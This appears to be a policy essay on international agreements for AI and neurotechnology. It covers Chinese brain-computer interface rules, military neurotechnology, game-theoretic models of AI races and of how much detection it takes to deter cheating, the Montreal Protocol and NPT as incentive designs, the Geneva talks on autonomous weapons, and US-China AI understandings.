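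China's rules on research are its easiest to check. Since December 2023, clinical studies that use invasive brain–computer interfaces to treat neurological or mental illness have needed a second review by outside experts, as well as the usual ethics approval. Non-binding guidelines from February 2024 also advise strict control of non-medical uses. In March 2026, China's medical device regulator approved an implanted interface from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with paralysis grasp objects. Such approvals create records that an outside body could examine if China agreed.

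The Chinese government is also promoting the industry, with targets for 2027 and 2030, and has its own interest in the data. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite a 2018 newspaper report that Chinese employers were monitoring workers' brains and that the government could collect the results. Under an international rule, such a state would inspect companies whose data it might want for itself. Other countries could have the same problem, since any intelligence agency might find neural data useful.

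### Military neurotechnology

Armies could use brain devices to control drones, monitor tired soldiers, speed up training or treat the wounded. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider drone control one of the most likely uses, but call it speculative that commanders could steer soldiers' behaviour through implants. Most of the work is still in laboratories. UNIDIR expects the first realistic uses to be in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and thinks special forces will probably be the first to use the devices in operations.

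This makes military research very hard to verify. An army hospital that tests an implant for memory loss after a head injury may also learn how to improve a healthy soldier's memory, and its records would accurately describe a medical trial. UNIDIR notes that military research has often begun with treatment and that the line between treatment and enhancement is increasingly blurred. Inspectors could look for healthy volunteers, but they would need access to soldiers' medical files, which few armies would allow. Soldiers are also less free than the mine's drivers to report the devices they are wearing.

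States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful, and UNIDIR argues that this applies to brain–computer interfaces that play a role in attacks. But each government reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the result, so even a review that keeps an unlawful device out of service may give rival states no evidence that it did.

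International law protects soldiers who have surrendered, but an implant might let them call in a strike without moving. UNIDIR warns that captors might treat anyone known to have such a system as a permanent threat. It suggests that users should be able to switch their implants off, and that a reliable third party should confirm that the implants are off. An X-ray would usually reveal an implant, but confirming that it was off would require knowledge of its software, which the soldier's army would want to keep secret. Armies might accept this check more readily than most others, since it would protect their own soldiers.

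Chavarriaga and colleagues expect major military powers to hesitate to give up the more disruptive devices, for fear of falling behind. Mantellassi and Madziwa think new approaches beyond export controls and existing talks on military AI are premature. They are probably right about a general ban, because nobody could yet say which devices it should cover or how to check them. Their argument is weaker against early reporting on programmes, which would be easier to start before those programmes became valuable.

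### What an international monitoring body could do

Nobody has proposed a detailed plan for a neurotechnology inspectorate. Chavarriaga and colleagues come closest, proposing tools to track trends in the technology, its reported effects and the policies that govern it. These tools would build on existing databases such as those of the OECD and UNESCO. UNIDIR suggests that states voluntarily report research with potential military significance. Both ideas would increase transparency, but neither provides for anyone to check whether reports are accurate. The reports that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention have the same limitation.

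Heilprin expects coordination to develop through dialogue, standards and institutional practice rather than a single treaty. A modest body could help by agreeing on a definition of neural data, collecting the results of national investigations and training regulators for countries that have none. It could also repeat the 30-company audit every year and pass complaints about a company to the country where it is based. Without the power to enter buildings, it would learn little about secret military work or what companies infer from old recordings.

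Implants would be the best place for an international inspection body to start checking compliance. Manufacturers could enter each implant's serial number in an international register when it leaves the factory, much as AI chip makers would for their chips. Hospitals would report which implants they had used or removed, and inspectors could compare those reports with the manufacturers' sales records. The register should list devices and hospitals but not patients' names, because a list of people with brain implants would be a target for theft.

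## When rival states gain from keeping an agreement

No court could make the United States or China keep an AI agreement, so each would have to prefer keeping it to breaking it. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party gains from keeping it as long as the others keep it too. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009) says that such an agreement lasts only while each party thinks it is better off. A government that wrongly expects to win an AI race may therefore abandon an agreement that benefits it.

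*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the idea to environmental treaties. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, a treaty is stable under Barrett's approach if no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members do better than they would without any cooperation. A treaty can pass this test and still achieve little. If three small countries agree not to build superintelligence and every other country prefers to stay outside, the treaty is stable but the race to build superintelligence continues.

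### Two games that an AI race might resemble

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. The table gives one state's payoffs in two versions of this choice. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| This state | Its rival | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | T | 5 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | R | 3 | 3 |
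| Races | Races | P | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | S | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. It differs only in that a state racing alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it might lose control of what it built. Each state now does best by doing whatever its rival does.

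If a state in the stag hunt thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is above one half. Inspectors therefore only need to reassure each side that the other is likely to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that reassurance makes cheating more tempting, so inspectors have to ensure that a state does worse by cheating than by complying.

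Researchers disagree about which game describes the rivalry between states over AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that states care about their capability relative to their rival's. A state that pauses alone then loses security at once, while the danger from unsafe AI comes later.

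Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these values, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government that values a lead slightly more than they do would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

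### How much detection deters cheating

States can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose once a year, and inspectors catch cheating with probability q in any year it happens. Once inspectors catch a state cheating, both states race permanently. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's.

A state that cheats for a year gains T − R. If inspectors catch it, it loses R − P in every later year. Those losses are worth δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) today, because δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ / (1 − δ). The state complies if the gain is no larger than q times that loss, which gives

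q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it.

With δ = 0.8, R = 3 and P = 1, the loss of future cooperation is worth 8. If T is 5, cheating gains 2, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If T is 11, cheating gains 8 and detection has to be certain. If T is any higher, detection alone can't deter cheating. A short-sighted government is also harder to deter. With δ = 0.5, the loss is worth only 2, so even T = 5 requires certain detection.

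A state that expects a decisive lead may value cheating at far more than 11. Success would also protect it from punishment, because a rival it could dominate would be unable to return to the old race. More inspectors help only if they catch the project before it succeeds. An agreement could instead limit how far a cheater can get, for example by capping chips at any one site, or increase the benefits of restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing designs for an agreement by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race.

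The formula leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating in 5% of years, the agreement would last 20 years on average even if nobody cheated. States could respond more mildly to a first alarm, but that would deter cheating less. The formula also assumes that the injured state will race forever, when both sides would soon want to renegotiate. Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that once parties can renegotiate, a treaty among three or more countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation. An agreement that depends mainly on two powers is less exposed to this problem.

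### Why a long horizon makes bargaining harder

The formula takes the terms of the agreement as given, but states first have to settle them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled both stages. Two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each preferring a different one, and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep it. A state will keep the deal if

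rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is how long the other side takes to detect cheating and respond. The state gains z per year from the deal and a per year from cheating, and loses c per year if there is no cooperation. With z = 0.5, a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the state does better by keeping the deal as long as the delay is less than almost seven years. If a is 10, that limit falls to about a year and a half. Lopsided deals are more fragile, because the state with the smaller share has more to gain by cheating.

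A state that cares more about the future is easier to hold to a deal, but it also has more reason to wait for a better one. At the same 10% discount rate, the states in one of Fearon's examples take a year on average to agree in the slowest case, and at 5% they would take two. Halving the discount rate therefore doubles both the longest delay in detecting cheating at which a deal still holds and the time the states take to agree on one.

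Fearon used this to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union kept up an arms race that both found costly. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was prepared to wait, arguing that the Soviet economy couldn't match American arms production indefinitely and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was easier to conclude, partly because each side could detect the other's tests from outside and resume its own. For six years, the two countries had failed to agree on a wider ban that required on-site inspections.

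These cases fit the theory but don't test it, since Fearon had no good measure of how much leaders valued the future. His result is also less certain when states can compromise between two deals. The theory still points to a real problem for AI agreements, because a permanent freeze would preserve whatever lead the United States had on the day it began, giving China good reason to hold out for different terms. Less would be at stake in a two-year freeze. But waiting for better terms is riskier than it was for Dulles, because one side could build the dangerous system while the talks continued.

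Fearon also explained that states have no reason to bargain hard over a deal they expect to be unable to verify, so a deal could suit both sides even if serious talks never start.

### What models of AI races add

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how costly losing control of it would be. They find four possible situations:

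| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

Adding subversion is useful because the simple games assume that both sides face the same choice. Preemption is most likely when the two sides are almost level. If the states think losing control would be bad enough, both can prefer a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving toward that view, but they cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what either power's leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

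Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes nearly the opposite, that making a shared catastrophe larger does nothing to deter racing. Suppose a powerful AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the loser. It costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 1,000. The first to deploy can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the loser −200, so going first is better by 70. If the catastrophe costs each state 10,000 instead, the figures are −1,930 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 70.

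The problem gets worse when each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170 in the first case and to 1,070 in the second, so a state that fears catastrophe more also has a stronger desire to be the one in charge.

The two papers disagree mainly about which choices remain. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. If neither deployed, both would get 0, far better than either of those outcomes, but Tan leaves this out because he assumes the race has already started. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. An agreement that let each state see whether the other had stopped would make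 restraint possible again. Without such an agreement, Tan's pessimism seems justified.

Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long such an agreement could last. In the paper's example, two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it started a year later, it would need 8.6 months, and a year after that, 5.7 months.

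In Gan's example, successful cheating is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and a race 1.0. To deter the follower, inspectors need a 32% chance of detecting its cheating before it catches up with the leader. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and monitoring costs more. After almost 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement could never start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which also rules out an agreement at the original cost.

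Gan chose the values to illustrate the argument, so month 19 is not a reliable date for planning a treaty. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it gives states a reason to limit the production of chips as well as their use. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates correctly. But Gan points out that it leaves a 68% chance that cheating succeeds, so it offers little protection against a government that miscalculates.

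In the model, fear of AI makes restraint more attractive but can also make the threat to punish cheating by resuming the race less credible. In a version where racing from the outset carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to the follower's cheating, so the threat does not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible only after about six months.

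### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

States can also change what they gain from cooperating. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did so in several ways, and every UN member has since joined it.

| Measure | How it worked | Effect on a country's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trade limits | From 1990, members stopped importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members | Staying out cost more |
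| Multilateral Fund | Rich members put up $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined | Joining cost poorer countries less |
| Grace periods | Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years | Joining didn't interrupt early growth |
| Substitutes | Chemical companies developed replacements for use in refrigerators and other products | Complying cost less |

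The trade limits made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves $5 million a year by staying out, but loses $100,000 of trade for each member. It would stay out if the treaty had 20 members, since it would lose only $2 million, but join if there were 60, since staying out would then lose it $6 million. Barrett observes that such limits can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

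A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that members will go through with it. If members cut production and kept trading with outsiders, however, factories could move to countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because members worried about this. He also argues that the payments made it fairer to threaten poor countries that had done little to cause the problem. But someone then had to make sure the rich countries paid, which they largely have. The fund has received more than $4.5 billion since 1991.

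The ozone problem was also easier to solve. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting back alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so the United States, the largest user of the chemicals, was not in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, could also hope to sell the replacements. A government that thinks AI will decide who dominates the world has no such reason to stop alone, and nothing that would make up for falling behind.

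### The nuclear exchange

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, commits members to help one another develop it, and vaguely promises disarmament talks. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

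Access to reactors probably explains only part of why states keep to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members never wanted a bomb, and countries such as Germany and Japan rely on American protection. A member also benefits if its neighbours stay without nuclear weapons.

Civilian nuclear help, offered as a reward for not building weapons, can also help a country build them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, however, found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes also make a country easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions.

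The reward for keeping an agreement also has to be unavailable to states that haven't joined it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual conditions. India could then buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. The group's members had reasons to want India as a partner, but the exemption made belonging to the treaty less valuable.

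### What an AI or neurotechnology agreement could offer

Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft agreement on superintelligence could attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These incentives could work much as those in the Montreal Protocol did. Members would sell advanced chips only to one another, and they would have good reason to enforce this limit because developers would otherwise move their data centres to countries outside the agreement. A country with no realistic hope of leading in AI would give up little by joining.

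The United States and China are harder to attract to an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their proposal, and cheaper access to AI would hardly compensate for that. The United States could offer China chips that it now restricts, but the form of the offer matters.

In the earlier example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If China also gets access to chips in monitored data centres abroad, worth 1 a year until inspectors catch it cheating, R rises to 4 and T to 6, and the detection needed falls to about 17%. If the United States instead ships the chips to China, where they could speed up a secret project, suppose R stays at 4 but T rises to 10. The detection needed is then 50%, and would be higher still if China could keep the chips after being caught. Remote access is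 therefore the safer reward, although China might not want to depend on a service that Washington could switch off.

Access to AI models is a poor reward for joining an agreement if members hand over the weights, because they can't take the weights back. Models that anyone can download also give states no reason to join. But continued use of existing AI could serve the same purpose as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. If existing systems can deliver most of the medical and economic benefits, states would give up less by banning more powerful ones.

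Tan proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is tolerable. With the numbers above, and a catastrophe that means a loss of 1,000 for each side, the loser would need almost 49% of the prize before the states stopped deploying too early. Few governments would promise that much, and a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals could refuse to share it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state approaching a decisive advantage tries to avert a preventive war by convincing its rival that it won't abuse that advantage. Sharing access from the beginning would be more convincing than promising to share later.

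Some neurotechnology rules need no reward for compliance. A government that wants to protect its workers' brain data gains from a ban even if other countries allow employers to collect it. Its payoff from keeping the agreement (R) is higher than its payoff from cheating (T), so under the formula, no detection is needed. Low stakes alone don't remove the need for detection. If T is 3.2, R is 3 and the payoff after the agreement collapses (P) is 2.8, the detection needed is still 25%, because the loss from a collapse has shrunk along with the gain from cheating.

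Countries are more likely to need a reward for keeping limits on enhancement, since they might gain economically by breaking them. Members could share treatments for paralysis or memory loss, along with the results of clinical trials. But some of the same devices might also enhance healthy people, so this reward, like a reactor, could help a country do what the agreement restricts. Members would also find it hard to withdraw a treatment from another country's patients because its government had cheated. Market access looks more promising. Members could approve one another's devices through a shared review and require manufacturers in non-member countries to go through each national review separately. If a government cheated, its manufacturers would lose the faster route to new sales, but patients could keep their existing implants and the care that goes with them.

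## How rival states negotiate rules on AI

Even when rival states would all gain from an agreement on AI, they have to settle who writes it and who can block it. If every state must consent, the least willing one largely decides how strong the text can be. Willing states can write a stronger treaty alone, but it won't bind the countries that stay out, which may be the ones that matter most. The United States and China can make a deal more quickly than a large group, but their deals so far have been short, and they have announced no way to check compliance.

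### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent 13 years seeking a consensus on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. They discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons likely to harm civilians indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. Its restrictions are set out in protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used. But they have not adopted a protocol since 2003, as Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

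The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up a formal expert group in 2016 and later endorsed 11 guiding principles. In December 2021 Switzerland, speaking for 16 countries, told them that the outcome of the group's latest work had "disappointed us deeply" (Switzerland, 2021). In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). This let the experts draft parts of a rule without deciding whether it would be binding.

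The experts agreed on these elements on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) describes them in detail. The elements cover, for example, a drone that an officer sends to patrol ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any tank it finds. The officer should set suitable limits on the area, the time and the kinds of target, and be able to shut the drone down where feasible. The elements don't cover a drone sent to destroy a particular tank at a particular time, because a person chose the target and the moment.

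The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sought bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose users can't predict their behaviour. The experts agreed on neither ban and mostly restated general principles of the existing law of war.

### How one objector can set the outcome

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. The rival proposals and the result, as 日本時事新聞 and Løvold report them, were:

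| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee on the subject | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

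Most governments wanted a binding text, though the counts vary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's figure of more than 100. In October, 163 countries had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the CCW to start negotiations. This count is higher partly because the Assembly has more members and partly because the resolution mentioned only "an instrument", which a government could support without wanting a treaty.

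According to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report from the conference by the Swiss newspaper WOZ, Russia caused trouble from the first day by demanding a change to the rules of procedure that would have stopped observers such as the EU from speaking. The parties never adopted an agenda and moved the talks on autonomous weapons into closed sessions.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs the last two days of the talks. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol", and at about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",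 and by half past three both were gone from the text. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the adopted text is consistent with this account.

The experts now have to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether that law needs to develop further, and report in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. According to Jurist, the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". It is at least some progress, because the experts will now write a whole text instead of its elements.

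Dropping the word "negotiate" from the Geneva mandate probably matters less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding convention five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention as the result, while the Geneva mandate doesn't mention a protocol or any prohibition. A state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can therefore argue that nobody promised either one.

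When talks require consensus, the government willing to accept the least can limit what all the others achieve. Suppose governments could score every possible mandate from 0, for ending the talks, to 10, for a protocol with strict bans. Most want an 8 but would accept anything above 0. The United States will accept at most a 4 and Russia at most a 2. A majority vote would produce an 8, but consensus produces a 2, and the result would rise only to 4 if Russia gave way. This may be roughly what happened in Geneva. Russia raised the last objections, but the United States also opposed a mandate for a treaty, so Russia's consent would not necessarily have been enough to produce one.

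An objector is in a stronger position if it can't make concessions. Delegates told Løvold that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Whether or not that was true, the claim left the other side to make all the concessions. Russia still had a reason to accept a weak mandate instead of blocking everything, because ending the talks would have given their supporters a stronger reason to move to a forum where Russia has no veto.

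Consensus also has advantages. Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss official at the conference, told WOZ that this was one of the last multilateral processes on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules on these weapons can be effective only if the countries with advanced technology take part. This argument is weak because those countries are unlikely to accept a rule that limits them. They have accepted none in 13 years, and the mandate gives each of them a veto for at least two more years.

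### The landmine treaty

Governments had a similar disappointment over anti-personnel landmines in May 1996, when the CCW's parties tightened the rules on these mines but let armies keep using them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated outside the CCW, and at the final talks in Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, was refused, and stayed out. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in 1999.

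The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though clearance work and changes in where wars were fought probably explain part of the fall.

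The mine ban treaty's effect on countries outside it is harder to judge. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, but it stopped exporting them in 1992, before anyone had drafted the ban. Russia has laid them on a large scale in Ukraine, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Five members on Russia's border have since left the treaty. This voluntary ban seems to have worked best where countries had little need for the weapon.

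### Moving autonomous weapons to the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do what Canada did, or they could use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and a majority vote is enough to adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Days later, the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified. China abstained in the vote, then joined in 2020.

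The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in 2024 the Assembly called for consultations in New York open to every UN member. The vote in October 2026 was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no and China abstained, but none of them could have stopped the other states from writing a treaty.

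Moving the talks could produce a treaty with the bans that the expert group couldn't agree on. Some countries might join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty, and members could refuse to sell parts for prohibited weapons. Even preparing to move might help in Geneva. In the scoring example, most governments accepted a 2 because the alternative was 0. If they could get a treaty worth 6 elsewhere, they could reject the 2 without ending up with 0, and Russia might have to offer more to keep the talks where it has a veto.

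On the other side, 日本時事新聞 notes that a protocol without Japan's neighbours or its American ally would bind Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. Autonomous weapons also matter more to armies than landmines did, because drones that choose their own targets keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Stigma would be a weaker tool too, because other countries would find it hard to shame a government for something they couldn't show it had done. A landmine in a field is visible evidence, but an autonomous drone may look just like one a pilot controls, and its owner may be able to turn one into the other with a software update.

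Supporters can attend the expert meetings and prepare a treaty at the same time. Doing both looks like the better course, because a binding protocol in 2028 needs the consent of two governments that have just refused to aim for one. However, a treaty would mostly bind its members and would probably take years to influence the major military powers, if it ever did.

A treaty that binds only willing countries would do much less to prevent superintelligence. If every country except the United States and China promised not to build it, the two countries most likely to build it could still do so. Chips are the main exception, because the few countries that dominate the supply chain could together restrict everyone else's access. But the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all depend on American protection or technology, so they would be unlikely to use this power against the wishes of the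 US government.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi made a statement on nuclear weapons that November. President Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Where it comes from | How anyone could check |
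|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements by both governments | No method announced |
| September 2026 | A channel for handling AI-related incidents | Written statements by both governments | Each side can see whether the other responds |
| September 2026 | To sign a memorandum on military crisis communications | China's written statement | Each side can see whether the other signs and uses it |
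| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary | No method announced |

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report on the September agreement, calls China's one-page statement "light on details". The two governments also planned a dialogue on AI for November. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid and nobody knew whether the government of the agent's home country was responsible. To be useful, the channel needs agreed rules on what to report and how soon, and officials who will answer calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

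The Shenzhen understanding is much less certain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and quotes no joint text or Chinese official. In the same interview, Bessent said at one point that people had to be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another that AI could not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement even in a single drone strike, while the second would let a drone choose its own targets as long as a person had approved the operation.

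Bessent also spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi agreed in September to use the same term. If the two governments ever negotiate limits on superintelligence in the usual sense, they will have to word them carefully, because a ban that used "SI" loosely could cover ordinary chatbots or be impossible to apply.

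The word "involved" is another weakness. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to help select about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a team of 20 dividing the work could have spent almost half an hour on each. Both arrangements involve people, but only the second gives them much chance of catching a mistake. One of the targets was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The US military has investigated but not published its findings.

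Neither country has much to gain from letting AI launch nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement may hold without verification. The November understanding would be harder to keep. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and each side will suspect that the other has stopped waiting. To verify compliance, inspectors would need access to command systems in use, which neither army is likely to allow.

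A deal between two powers also leaves out everyone else. Russia is free to ignore the Shenzhen understanding, and the countries that wanted a treaty in Geneva had no part in it. Bessent described the understanding on Friday 20 November, a few hours before the Geneva conference gave up on a mandate for a treaty. The United States accepted language about human responsibility in both negotiations, but in Geneva it resisted a legal duty.

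### Chip curbs and the supply-chain accord

The United States was restricting China's access to chips while it negotiated. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Bessent, the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over chips unresolved.

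The new controls make it harder to offer China rented access to monitored chips as a reward for keeping an agreement. The United States has curtailed that access without asking for any limit on AI in return. It could still offer to restore access, but the offer will be worth less each year if China builds enough chips of its own. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

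The United States is also organising its partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no limits on AI. It is meant to make members less dependent on rivals, mainly China.

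Pax Silica's members could support a wider agreement by keeping a shared register of the chips they make and sell, but China would have little reason to trust a register run by a group formed to reduce dependence on China. The accord gives the United States more bargaining power, but it also gives China another reason to build a separate supply chain, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

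### The United Nations and the call for red lines

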